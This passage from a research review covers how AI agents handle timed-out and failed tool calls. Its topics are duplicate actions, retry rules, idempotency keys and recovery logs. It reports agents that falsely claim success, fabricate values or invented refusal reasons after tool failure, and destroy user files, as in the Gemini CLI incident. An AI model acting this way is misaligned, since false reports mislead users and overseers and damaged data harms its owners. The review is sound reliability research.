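To compare their influence, Li fitted a statistical model that predicts which episodes contain a duplicate. McFadden's pseudo-*R*² measures how well it does, where 0 means no better than predicting the average rate every time and 1 means perfect prediction. How much a factor improves the prediction depends on which others are already included, so Li added the factors in every possible order and averaged each one's contribution. This is called a Shapley decomposition. With eight models in the minimal harness, it gave these shares:

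| | All faults together | Faults a read-back can resolve | Late commit and redelivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool contract | 36% | 30% | 81% |
| Type of fault | 56% | 18% | 10% |
| AI model | 9% | 53% | 8% |
| Pseudo-*R*² | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Episodes with a duplicate | 11% and 66% combined: 38% | 11% | 66% |

When all faults are analyzed together, the choice of model appears almost irrelevant. About 85% of the duplicates come from late commits and redelivery, so the type of fault predicts most of the outcome. Among the faults that a read-back can resolve, the type of fault no longer makes such a large difference, and the largest factor is whether the model is careful or careless.

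Li planned the combined analysis in advance but added the separate ones later, so the separate results are exploratory. The shares also depend on what the study included. When Li repeated the analysis on the harness experiment, which used only frontier models, the model's share of the resolvable faults fell from 53% to 39%, because those models behave more alike.

Li's claim that only the tool contract matters for the other two faults is too strong for late commits. GPT-6 Astra duplicated the action in 25% of late commits (95% confidence interval 13% to 42%) and Grok 4.7 in 72% (55% to 85%), and the intervals do not overlap. The model's share is only 8% partly because the calculation also includes redelivery, where all the models do equally badly. A model can avoid a late duplicate by escalating or reporting that it is unsure, but without a key or outside information, it can't also guarantee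 that the task gets done.

With the same models, duplicate rates were similar in the three production harnesses (27% in Copilot CLI, 29% in Hermes and 30% in Codex CLI) and the minimal harness (26%). But Li gave all of them the same opening instructions and restricted them to Limbo's tools, which removed some of their usual differences.

When the software silently repeated failed requests up to three times, as many programs do by default, the share of episodes completed without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%. Every time the acknowledgement of an unprotected write was lost, the software duplicated the write before the model received any response. The guard raised the share for the weakest of the four models, MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, from 59% to 76%.

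The guard did not help the stronger models, and it made GPT-6 Sol perform worse. After being told that the guard would check any identical repeat before allowing it, GPT-6 Sol escalated in 3% of late-commit episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The guard could not detect pending requests either, so the model was relying on a check that could miss the original request.

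A simpler tool that checks before repeating had equally little effect on the frontier models. Li modelled it on *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), which acknowledges that "a small window" for duplicates remains when a service has no keys. Its size depends on how long requests stay in flight, and with Limbo's delays, most late commits fall within it.

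Across the full range of faults, even software with access to every pending request completed only 87% of episodes without a duplicate. Nearly all the other episodes involved redeliveries to services without keys, which no program on the agent's side can prevent.

### From the sandbox to real tools

Limbo measures what happens once a fault has occurred. Its 56% duplication rate for late commits doesn't apply to all timed-out actions in practice, because most real timeouts may have other causes. The services are simulated, and their keys work perfectly, which may not be true of real services. The thousands of episodes come from only twelve task templates, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests, which is why the confidence intervals are wide.

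*Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that production services running language models have returned timeout errors for calls that their back ends later completed. Repeating such a call mostly wastes computing time, but repeating a payment that went through after a timeout error would charge the customer twice.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Limbo uses, leaves this problem largely to developers. Under MCP's *Cancellation* (2026), a client whose request times out should cancel it and stop waiting, but the server may already have finished the request or be unable to cancel it. The client should ignore any response that arrives later, even though that response could show the agent that the action had succeeded.

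A broken connection has similar effects. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), since July 2026 a client that loses the connection must resend the request under a new request number. The server therefore cannot recognise the repeat by its number, and the listed changes include no standard idempotency key to identify it instead. A server can mark a tool as safe to repeat, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes this mark as a hint that clients must not rely on unless they trust the server. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that the client is responsible for making repeats safe and that developers may overlook this entirely.

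*Tasks*, an optional extension to the Model Context Protocol, comes closer to what an agent needs after a timeout. The server can answer a call with a handle, which works like the job number in an interim reply. Checking the job's status with this handle would resolve many cases of late commits, since the status can show that a job is pending before its effect is visible. But the handle arrives in the reply to the original call, so if the network loses that reply, the agent can't check the status. Nor can it look for the job in a list, because the July revision removed the command that listed a server's tasks.

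## When is a retry justified, and what does preventing duplicates leave unsolved?

After a timeout, an agent can safely repeat a request if the service will recognise the repeat and not carry it out again, or if the first attempt has definitely ended without doing anything. Checking for the action's effect and finding none doesn't establish either condition. Even if the service recognises every repeat, the agent may still not know whether its action happened, and an action with several steps may have stopped halfway.

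### The rule

In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu write the two situations as one formula. Let *a* be the proposed retry, including any idempotency key it carries, *o* what the agent has observed, and *c* what it knows about the tool's guarantees. A "world" is one possible account of what happened to the first attempt, and *W*(*o*, *c*) is the set of worlds that fit everything the agent knows. Then

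AdmitRetry(*a*; *o*, *c*) = ProtectedReplay(*a*, *c*) ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W*(*o*, *c*) [Terminal(*w*) ∧ EffectFree(*w*)].

The part before the "or" sign (∨) is true if the service guarantees that this retry cannot have a second effect. This requires that the first attempt carried the same key and content, and that the service still has the key on file. The part after the sign is true if, in every world that fits, the first attempt is over (Terminal) and has changed nothing (EffectFree). If the request is still in a queue in even one such world, a retry without a key is ruled out.

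If no world fits, for instance because a lookup contradicts the tool's documentation, the second part is automatically true because there is no world in which it could fail. Liu and colleagues therefore require the agent to treat this case as an error rather than as permission.

The rule is strict because it ignores how much harm each error does. In the earlier example with exponential delays, a retry after 30 seconds of silence prevents an omission 26% of the time and creates a duplicate 74% of the time, so it is worthwhile if an omission does at least 2.8 times as much harm as a duplicate. That may be true of a fire alarm but is unlikely for a payment. But an agent seldom knows these probabilities, and the rule doesn't require them.

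### Three worlds behind one empty lookup

Suppose the announcement of version 2.4 timed out and the agent finds nothing in the channel. *RetryBench* considers three worlds that fit this evidence. The number of announcements that customers' colleagues end up seeing depends on the agent's next choice:

| Choice | First attempt failed for good | First attempt is still running | First attempt worked but is not visible yet |
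|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry without a key or with a new one | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, or leave the matter unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop and report completion | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The unprotected retry succeeds in the first world, so it would get full marks on a test that used only that world. Leaving the matter unresolved never creates a duplicate, but in the first world it means nobody announces the release. An agent that never retries would therefore get a perfect score on a test that counted only duplicates.

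Stopping and reporting completion produces the right number of announcements in two of the three worlds, which is better than the unprotected retry. But the agent has no evidence for its report, which is false in the first world. The researchers weighted the three worlds equally for scoring, and these weights are not estimates of how common each world is. They also allowed only one decision, so waiting brought no new information, whereas a real agent can check again after waiting.

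### A label that changes the decision

Liu and colleagues then tested whether models follow the rule when the prompt includes all the guarantees. In four software tasks, such as opening an issue or publishing a release, a call had timed out and a lookup had found nothing. The researchers told the models that the lookup could be out of date, that the original attempt could still take effect, and that the service recognised repeat requests with the original key for 24 hours. The right choice was to retry with that key.

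Some prompts also displayed a second key, which was invalid for the request. GPT-5.6 Luna's 40 decisions under each wording were:

| Description of the invalid key | Retried with the valid key | Unjustified retry | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invalid key shown | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

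GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the valid key in all 40 decisions under every wording. All three models ran without reasoning.

Luna's 11 unjustified retries all used the invalid key. When the researchers replayed the 40 decisions from that row in each of the three worlds, 41 of the 120 replays ended with exactly one effect and a finished task. Eleven of those 41 succeeded only by luck, because the first attempt had failed.

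The last row of the table is harder to explain. Describing the second key as unrelated led Luna to give up in 18 cases, although it had a valid key that had not changed. Neither this wording nor "alternative key string" caused any duplicates, so counting duplicates would not show the difference between them.

The pattern held when Liu and colleagues tried three new phrases of each kind. Luna used the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions with "recovery key" phrases, 113 with neutral phrases and 93 with "unrelated" ones. Results also varied between individual phrases. Luna used the key in 39 of 40 decisions with "not suggested for use" but in 25 of 40 with "not an endorsement".

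The result supports Li's suggestion that the harness should attach the key itself, because then the model has no key to choose. It doesn't show that Luna is sensitive to meaningless changes in wording, because "candidate recovery key" is arguably misleading information.

A second study tested Terra and GPT-5.4 on all 24 orderings of the four actions listed in the prompt (retry, stop, wait and unresolved). Terra retried in 80% of decisions when "retry" came first and 98% when it came later, while GPT-5.4 did so in 57% and 82%, respectively. Most of the difference came from two of the four tasks, and Liu and colleagues designed the main statistical test after seeing the results. Because almost every answer was either "retry" or "unresolved", the results don't fully separate the effect of one option's position from that of the other.

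These prompts included no key, so every retry violated the formula. The researchers don't count these retries as mistakes, because the prompts never explained that a lookup could be out of date. Still, both models retried most of the time in either position, which matters more in practice than the order effect.

An agent that chooses carefully once can still be careless over a whole task. In a supporting test, Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions, yet in Limbo it duplicated 65% of late commits. The tasks and settings differ, and an agent in Limbo also has many more opportunities to resend the request.

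### Checking before retrying

Two other studies tested what helps an agent recover. In *Did It Happen?*, Sun (2026) gave five models identical timeouts in pairs of software tasks, where the action had gone through in only one task of each pair. According to Li, the models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a stable key or could query the action's status. Sun's 81 task templates leave out actions that were half-finished or whose effects were slow to appear, so a status query could always show whether the action had gone through.

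In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor and colleagues put the check into a software wrapper around the tools. After an unclear result, the wrapper waits briefly and tests whether the intended change is in place. The test returns true, false or unknown, and the wrapper repeats the request only if the answer is false. The test has to cover the whole change, because an invoice record can exist without its amount.

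The experiments used Gemini Flash-Lite on two tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice, with 25 runs per setting. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper lowered the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. The paper describes the reduction as significant in all six settings, but its table gives *p*-values of 0.0502 and 0.0622 for two of them, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

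A separate comparison leaves it unclear whether the retry was worth having. An agent that retried without checking completed about 58% of tasks, one that checked and then retried completed 72%, and one that checked but never retried completed 80%. The last two results are too close to rank on such a small test. Even the version without retries had duplicates in about 20% of runs, perhaps because the model could call the tool again after the wrapper reported a failure.

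### Keys work only where services honour them

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery on 12 workflows, including renewing a subscription and migrating a database. In the main study, the service carried out a write but the agent received an error. The researchers paired each of these runs with a fault-free run that used the same random seed, so they could exclude tasks the model could not do even without the fault.

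The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, both small and old by late 2026. They completed 83.5% of the fault-free runs. When the fault-free run in a pair succeeded, the models recovered from the fault in the other run 42.8% of the time with naive retry, which repeats a failed call up to three times, and 53.5% of the time when every write also carried a key.

The gain of 10.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 24.2, and after correction for multiple comparisons the *p*-value is 1.00. Sah and colleagues therefore did not establish an overall benefit. The 960 paired runs per method come from only 12 workflows, and the result depends heavily on which services those workflows use:

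- Three services recognised keys. With keys, agents recovered every time and created no duplicates.
- On three others a repeat did no harm, because it overwrote the same data or the database rejected it.
- The remaining six had no protection. On five of them, naive retry duplicated the write in 400 of 400 runs. Attaching keys made no difference, since these services ignored them.

The 400 out of 400 result follows almost directly from the design, because the first write had always taken effect, the rule was to repeat it after an error, and nothing recognised the repeat. The result shows what such a retry rule does after an acknowledgement is lost, but not how often that happens.

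Recovery stayed low with the newer models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. It was 21.5% with naive retry and 33.2% with keys, a gain that also narrowly missed significance after correction (*p* = 0.053). When all 12 services were made to honour keys, recovery rose to 97.2%, with no duplicates. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 came from empty or invalid model replies before any tool call. In the other four, the service correctly ignored the repeated call, but the model then failed to finish the task.

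### Actions that stop halfway

A key identifies a single call, so it can't repair a workflow that broke off between steps. Sah and colleagues tested this with the two newer models on four workflows, placing the fault at three different points. The table shows the percentage of runs that recovered:

| Method | Before any change | Halfway through | After the change, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77 | 0 | 43 |
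| Keys, where services honour them | 77 | 0 | 46 |
| Check before retrying | 77 | 26 | 75 |

If the fault comes before any change is made, plain retrying works as well as any other method. If it comes halfway through, checking first was the only one of these methods that ever led to recovery, and only in one workflow, a cloud deployment. The software found the new version already listed in the service's public catalogue, so it skipped the deployment and went on to switch traffic over.

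The other three workflows failed for different reasons. Git had left a lock file that blocked further commands, and the agent had no repair step. A storage service did not show half-finished uploads, so the software sent the data again. A database had created a table without recording that the migration had run. To recover, an agent would have needed to see the partial state and have a permitted action to fix it.

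Keys solved the problem of partial batches in Limbo, but only because Limbo's services resumed an interrupted batch under the original key. A series of calls to separate services can't be resumed this way unless a developer builds that ability.

### Preventing a repeat does not reveal the outcome

Xu's *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* removes the parts of a recovery system one at a time to isolate each one. The full version keeps a ledger, a saved record of each intended action and its status, and sends a key that the target service honours. After a failure, it also performs reconciliation, which means querying the service about what happened and correcting the ledger to match.

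In one set of trials, the service carried out the action but its reply was lost or late. The results on Linux were:

| Version | Repeated effects | Outcome still unknown | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three simpler versions | 66 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Ledger and key, no reconciliation | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Ledger, key and reconciliation | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

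The simpler versions had no means of recovery, so their last two figures follow from their design. The other two rows make a more informative comparison because they differ only in reconciliation. Without it, the key prevented every duplicate, but the harness never confirmed that the action had succeeded. In the deployment example, the company would have exactly one announcement, but the agent could not report that.

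Xu also tested a version that kept the key but removed the ledger and related functions. Again, no action happened twice, but recovery succeeded in only 200 of 300 trials, compared with 300 of 300 for the full version. Xu removed four functions together, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered.

The simpler versions avoided a repeat in 34 of the 100 trials because the action changed a case's state only if the case was still in the expected old state. The service therefore rejected the second request. This prevents duplicates without a key, but the rejection looks like a failure, so an agent has to read the current state to learn that the first request worked.

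These trials provide little evidence about models, because Xu replayed 96 saved model responses and ran no model during the tests. The target was also a local database built for the study, which made reconciliation easier than it would be with a service that shows changes late.

Reliability reduced speed. On Windows, the full version handled 3 actions per second, compared with 21 for the simplest. Its median delay was only about 91 milliseconds longer, which hardly matters if the agent spends seconds on each model call. A more serious problem appeared when the harness could not save its evidence of what had happened. It left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it could not mark them complete without that evidence.

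### Recording an action before it runs

A timeout at least leaves a running agent with the knowledge that it sent something. If the harness itself crashes, that knowledge can disappear too. One of the rules that Joshi tested is therefore to log an action with side effects before running it. A complete procedure has four steps:

1. The harness saves the intended action, its arguments and its key, and marks it as in progress.
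2. It sends the request.
3. When the result arrives, the harness saves it and marks the action as finished.
4. After a crash, it looks for actions still marked as in progress and asks the service about each one.

If the harness crashes between steps 1 and 2, nothing has happened in the outside world, but if it crashes between steps 2 and 3, the action may have gone through. The saved record is the same in both cases, so it cannot justify a retry on its own. The restarted agent can still use it to find which actions to check. If the harness logged actions only after taking them, a crash could leave a payment with no trace in the log.

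Finished actions are simpler to handle. *AgentRewind* (2026) restarts an agent by feeding it the saved model replies and tool results up to a chosen point, which restores its history without calling the model again or repeating any tool calls. This works only for calls whose results the harness had saved.

For unfinished actions, Xu's system distinguishes three responses from the service: the action happened, it did not happen, or its outcome is unknown. If the outcome is unknown, the system leaves the action unresolved. "Did not happen" must mean that the request can no longer take effect, and an empty listing is not enough to establish that.

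A record is of little use if the harness can't query the service. Sah and colleagues also tested a local journal that recorded attempted writes but couldn't check the services' state, so it simply retried. In the main study, it recovered in 43.9% of cases, compared with 42.8% for naive retry.

The record is also a good source of keys. Sah and colleagues computed each key from the task, the tool and its arguments, so two identical calls in one task always shared a key. This works for retries, but an agent told to buy two identical gift cards would get only one. Mansoor and colleagues also included the time period, so the same call repeated in a later period would get a new key and lose its protection against duplication. Xu's harness gives each intended action its own identifier and builds the key from that identifier and the content. This avoids both problems as long as the harness can distinguish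 a repeated attempt from a new request.

Databases have used this kind of log for decades, but an agent's actions are harder to recover. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues at Meta, 2026) explains that a database log records exactly what each transaction reads and writes, so the database can redo or undo it mechanically. An agent may run any program it has just written, with no predefined way to undo it. LogAct saves each intended action before running it. After a crash, the model reads the log, writes small programs to inspect its environment, then finishes or reverses the interrupted action.

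In a test on a long file-checking job, an agent resumed this way without repeating any completed work. But files are easy to inspect. Balakrishnan and colleagues also say they cannot guarantee a clean recovery, because recovery depends on the model's judgement.

Even a careful log leaves a gap between an action and the record of its result. If a crash falls in that gap, *L3M* (2026), a harness that saves every action before starting it, still needs the service to resolve the call or repeat it safely. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) closes the gap for changes within a database by having the database save the change and its receipt in a single transaction, so that either both exist or neither does. The agent may record "order placed" as a fact only once it has that receipt. The prototype added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per change. A chat post or an email goes through someone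 else's service, so the harness still has to ask that service whether the message was sent.

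## Why do agents report success when the action was not done or no result came?

By convention, exit status 0 means that a shell command succeeded, so an agent that reads a 0 has some reason to believe the command did its work. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the term "return assumption" for the idea that each tool call returns within a bounded time with the requested action finished. They found that this assumption often fails for commands that ask a question before acting.

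Suppose the deploying agent runs a script that prints "Replace 2.3 in production? [y/N]" and waits for someone to type y. The model can't answer, because it doesn't run again until the command ends. What happens next depends on how the harness has connected the script's input:

- With *closed input*, the script reads an end-of-file marker, which means that no reply will ever come. Many programs then take the default answer, here "no". The script leaves version 2.3 in place and returns status 0, because declining is not an error.
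- With *open input*, such as a terminal at which nobody types, the script waits until the harness's time limit.

In the first case, the agent reads a success for a deployment that never happened.

### How commands behave when nobody answers

To measure this, Yang and colleagues built LITMUS, a catalogue of 158 invocations of 77 programs that ask for a confirmation, a password, a menu choice or something similar. They ran each one without giving a reply and then checked whether the requested action had happened. A few invocations could not run under every condition, so the totals differ:

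| Outcome without a reply | Closed input (156) | Open pipe (157) | Terminal (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited until stopped | 14 | 101 | 123 |
| Failed with an error status | 81 | 35 | 0 |
| Returned status 0 without acting | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Acted without the confirmation | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Finished normally | 31 | 13 | 2 |

With closed input, about half of the invocations failed visibly, so the agent could see that something went wrong. Another 18 returned status 0 without acting. For example, `docker system prune` removed nothing, and `rm -i` left the files in place. In another 12 cases, the program went ahead without asking, as when `ssh-keygen` created a key with an empty passphrase.

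The 18 commands make up 11.5% of a catalogue of commands chosen because they prompt for input, so the share among all commands must be much lower. But the condition that causes the problem is common. Of eight widely used harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, seven close a plain command's input when no terminal is attached.

Yang and colleagues also searched 89,047 agent runs in three public collections and found 1,345 calls that were waiting for input. They replayed 123 distinct waits from one collection, and 70 of the commands waited again. Closing the input ended all 70 waits, and 41 of the commands then returned status 0, although 12 of those 41 had not done their work. None of the tasks involved had a confirmation question before the requested action itself, so these collections can't show how often such a question leads to a false report in practice.

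### Detecting what a process is waiting for

Yang and colleagues' system, RECEIPT, keeps the input open and detects when a command is waiting for a reply. Silence alone is poor evidence that a command is waiting, so RECEIPT reads the process's state from the kernel, the core of the operating system.

A program that needs input makes a system call such as `read`, and the kernel suspends it until data arrives. Every 0.1 seconds, RECEIPT looks up which system call *s* each thread of the command is in and the set *D* of inputs on which the call is waiting. A thread is a candidate if

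*s* ∈ *S*in ∧ *D* ∩ *C* ≠ ∅ ∧ *D* ∩ *F* = ∅.

*S*in contains the system calls that can wait for input. *C* contains the inputs that RECEIPT controls, such as the command's terminal, and *F* contains the inputs that another party could fill, such as a network connection. The deployment script meets all three conditions while it waits for an answer to its question. A script waiting for a server's response does not, because its connection belongs to *F*. RECEIPT confirms the wait once the conditions have held for one second with no output and almost no processor use.

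RECEIPT detected waits in 102 (85%) of 120 Linux invocations that wait at a terminal, after a median of 1.1 seconds. It raised no false alarms on 119 control commands. Stopping every command after one second without output would have killed 82 of those controls. Of the 18 invocations RECEIPT missed, 15 never waited when it launched them. The other three were `npm` commands that kept drawing an animated spinner, so their output never stopped.

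RECEIPT then interrupts the command and returns a receipt containing the program's name, the text of its question and a warning that any earlier effects are unverified. The agent decides what to do next. In the deployment example, it could rerun the script with an option that answers the question in advance.

### TRIPWIRE: does the agent still report success?

TRIPWIRE, the same team's benchmark, has 25 pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair have the same instructions and hidden check of the final state. In the "trap" version, a small change, such as a different command option, makes the program prompt for an answer before it does what the agent needs.

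In the main experiment, five models each attempted 15 traps three times in a harness called mini-SWE-agent. A run counts as a false success if the agent declared the task done but the check failed. The results for the 225 runs per condition were:

| Condition | Tasks completed | False successes | Median run time | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed input | 153 | 34 | 53 s | 4.4 million |
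| Plain terminal | 158 | 28 | 105 s | 10.4 million |
| RECEIPT, but only a one-line notice | 162 | 20 | 66 s | 7.8 million |
| RECEIPT | 176 | 9 | 62 s | 7.9 million |

RECEIPT lowered the share of false successes to 4%, from 15% with closed input. More than half of that reduction remained when the agent read only the command's output and a one-line notice of the interruption. RECEIPT used 24% fewer tokens than the plain terminal but almost twice as many as closed input. Closed input uses few tokens because commands end at once, whether or not they have worked.

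The five models, four versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, were all old by late 2026. The researchers ran three more old models but used them only for rankings. With all eight models included, false successes fall from 67 of 360 runs with closed input to 26 with the one-line notice and 18 with the full receipt. The full receipt was not best for every model, since Llama 3.3 70B had 14 false successes with closed input, 7 with the full receipt and 4 with a plain terminal. By tasks completed, it ranked seventh of eight with closed input and third with a terminal, so a leaderboard partly measures the harness unless every model is run with the same input connection.

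Telling the agent to check its work made little difference. With closed input, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B completed 33 of 45 trap runs and falsely reported success in 6. With an added instruction to verify the goal before finishing, it completed 35 and falsely reported success in 5.

An open terminal can also cause damage if the harness types the agent's commands into it in advance. In one task, an agent using the harness Terminus 2 had queued the command `cd ..` to follow a database migration. The migration script stopped to ask a question, Terminus 2 typed `cd ..` as the answer, and the script rebuilt the database. RECEIPT holds back such keystrokes until the agent has read the question. In Terminus 2, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B completed all 25 traps with RECEIPT and 17 without it, although each task was run only once in each condition.

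Harnesses can also mislead an agent by ending a process without notice. In a separate test on Windows, Codex CLI killed a 100-second job after 10 to 14 seconds, and the agent answered that the job was still running.

### Answers without usable data

Some agents give an answer even when the tool they need to look it up fails. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this with 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as what the balance of a particular account is. The model had to call a tool, which never returned a usable value, no matter how often the model retried.

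The tool returned an error status for two of the eight types of failure, timeouts and server errors. For the other six, it returned the status "ok" with a value that was missing, redacted, corrupted, out of date, cut off or in the wrong format.

Sethi and colleagues counted two kinds of response in their dishonest rate. The first is fabrication, which means giving a value without a warning. If the tool returned "#Zx!!" as the balance, an agent would be fabricating if it invented a figure such as $4,182.30 or told the user that the balance is "#Zx!!". The second is a refusal with an invented reason, such as not being allowed to access account balances.

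The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the rate varied with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the question:

| System prompt | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| No instruction about tool results | 10.2% |
| Base the answer on the value the tool returned | 14.1% |
| A stronger version of that instruction | 12.1% |
| Prompt of the smolagents framework | 12.1% |
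| Prompt of the LlamaIndex framework | 13.4% |
| Prompt of the CrewAI framework | 24.7% |

The LlamaIndex and CrewAI figures come from a simpler test procedure, so they are only roughly comparable with the rest. The researchers also read the prompts of nine frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails.

The type of failure mattered much more than the prompt. With the prompt from the table's second row, the rates were:

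| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Status "ok", value redacted | 45.3% |
| Status "ok", value corrupted | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", value out of date or unavailable | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", needed field absent | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", empty result | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Server error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | 0.0% |

The overall rate of 14.1% is the average of these eight types, which were equally common in the test. It would be 18.8% if no failure came with an error status. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest answers in its 86 cases with a timeout notice. Not every model does this well, as Llama 3.3 70B's failures in Mazumder and Lia's test showed, but a missing result seems to be much less of a problem when the tool or harness marks it as missing.

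Sethi and colleagues then added a short instruction to the prompt. The model had to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, choosing the second if the tool had not returned a usable value. The dishonest rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Of the 688 questions in the comparison, 92 improved and one got worse. Adding an instruction to verify the result, without a set way to declare failure, lowered the rate only to 6.5%. The researchers conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering.

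The instruction also lowered the rate with the three framework prompts, though not as far. With CrewAI's prompt, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the subject areas reserved for the final test. A harness can use ordinary code to search for the status line and avoid passing an answer marked FAILED to the next step as data.

Every tool result in this benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have passed. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often the instruction would lead a model to reject a good result. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model of the same family. The researchers checked those labels against one human annotator's on only 30 responses.

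### When part of the data arrives

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, used longer tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. Each of the 30 tasks had a second route to the correct answer, so an agent could recover from the fault. They graded the final answer as correct, as an honest failure if the agent reported no result, or as fabricated if it contained a wrong or unsupported value. The results of 2,100 runs with faults were:

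| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, because the two models behaved differently when they failed to recover.

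These agents fabricated answers in 14.7% of runs with timeouts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never gave a dishonest answer after a timeout. The grading probably explains part of the difference, because all of their wrong answers were counted as fabricated, even those caused by ordinary mistakes in a long task. The agents could also get other data from which to build a wrong answer.

The most harmful fault was an incomplete result, which led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs. In one case, an agent received only half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

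Sethi and colleagues found a rate of only 3.5% for cut-off results. The rate was low because their results ended before the requested value, which made the gap obvious. The sales table, by contrast, was still a valid table. The rate seems to depend on whether the remaining data supports a plausible answer.

Kaynar and colleagues confirmed this by changing only the content of the faulty result. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the result was partial, 19.8% when it was empty and 16.0% when it was a message that the data was unavailable.

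### Does retrying prevent fabrication?

Kaynar and colleagues report that fabrication was concentrated in runs with at most one retry. These are the figures for faults that never went away:

| Retries of a visibly failing call | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

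This table does not show that retrying prevents fabrication. The first row contains about 93% of the fabrications, but it also contains 86% of the runs. Agents fabricate most when the result is partial, and those runs usually fall into the first row because a partial result does not look like a failure. When the tool denied access, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. Agents that retried three or more times were also correct much less often than those that retried once or not at all.

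Kaynar and colleagues describe "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and builds on it. The table counts against another explanation, that agents invent answers out of desperation after many failed attempts. When a result was partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. The other runs are too few to show whether repeating the call more than once helps, and in this test a repeated call would have returned faulty data again.

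An instruction to be honest has little effect when the agent doesn't notice the fault. Telling agents to report missing data and never invent values lowered fabrication from 15% to 6% when the tool denied permission. When the tool returned partial results, the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. Removing the agent's reasoning before each action raised fabrication across all faults from 17.3% to 25.6%.

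The researchers also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, monitor the agents, while ordinary code checked whether the numbers in an answer appeared in the tool results or followed from them. This lowered fabrication across all faults from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. With partial results, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. If an agent adds up only the rows it received, the total is consistent with the tool results, so the check accepts it.

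The agent or the monitor can catch that error only if it knows that rows are missing. A tool could indicate this by returning "rows 1 to 50 of 100" along with the data. Sethi and colleagues likewise suggest making silent failures explicit before the result reaches the model.

### The Gemini CLI incident

When an agent bases further actions on a false success, the result can be worse than a wrong number. A user reported that this is how Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, destroyed their files in July 2025.

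The user was Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who posted his account online as anuraag2601 under the title *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, the incident began when Gupta asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. The agent ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, but did not notice that no folder had been created.

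The agent then moved the files as if the folder existed. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the moves overwrote all but one file, and attempts to undo the damage failed. Files can be overwritten this way because moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist may rename the file to the folder's name. Each further move then replaces the file from the previous one.

The agent later wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the moves as successful. That explanation fits the outcome, but it is only the model's interpretation after the fact. The account of the incident comes from one user's report and log. If the account is right, listing the directory before the first move would have shown that the folder was missing.

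### Reports of actions the agent never took

An agent can also report a result when no tool has run. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, traced many such cases to a fault in an older kind of harness, in which the model writes its tool calls as plain text. A line beginning "Action:" requests a tool, and a line beginning "Final Answer:" ends the task.

The fault works like this:

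1. A user asks for the weather in Mumbai.
2. The model writes an action line that requests the weather tool. Nothing makes it stop there, so it goes on to write a final answer with a temperature.
3. The harness searches the reply for a final answer first. It finds one and ends the task.
4. The weather tool never runs, and the user receives a temperature that the model made up.

Gurram examined 469 runs of commercial models in which no tool had been called. In all but seven, a single reply contained both the request for a tool and the final answer, so the answer could not have taken the tool's result into account.

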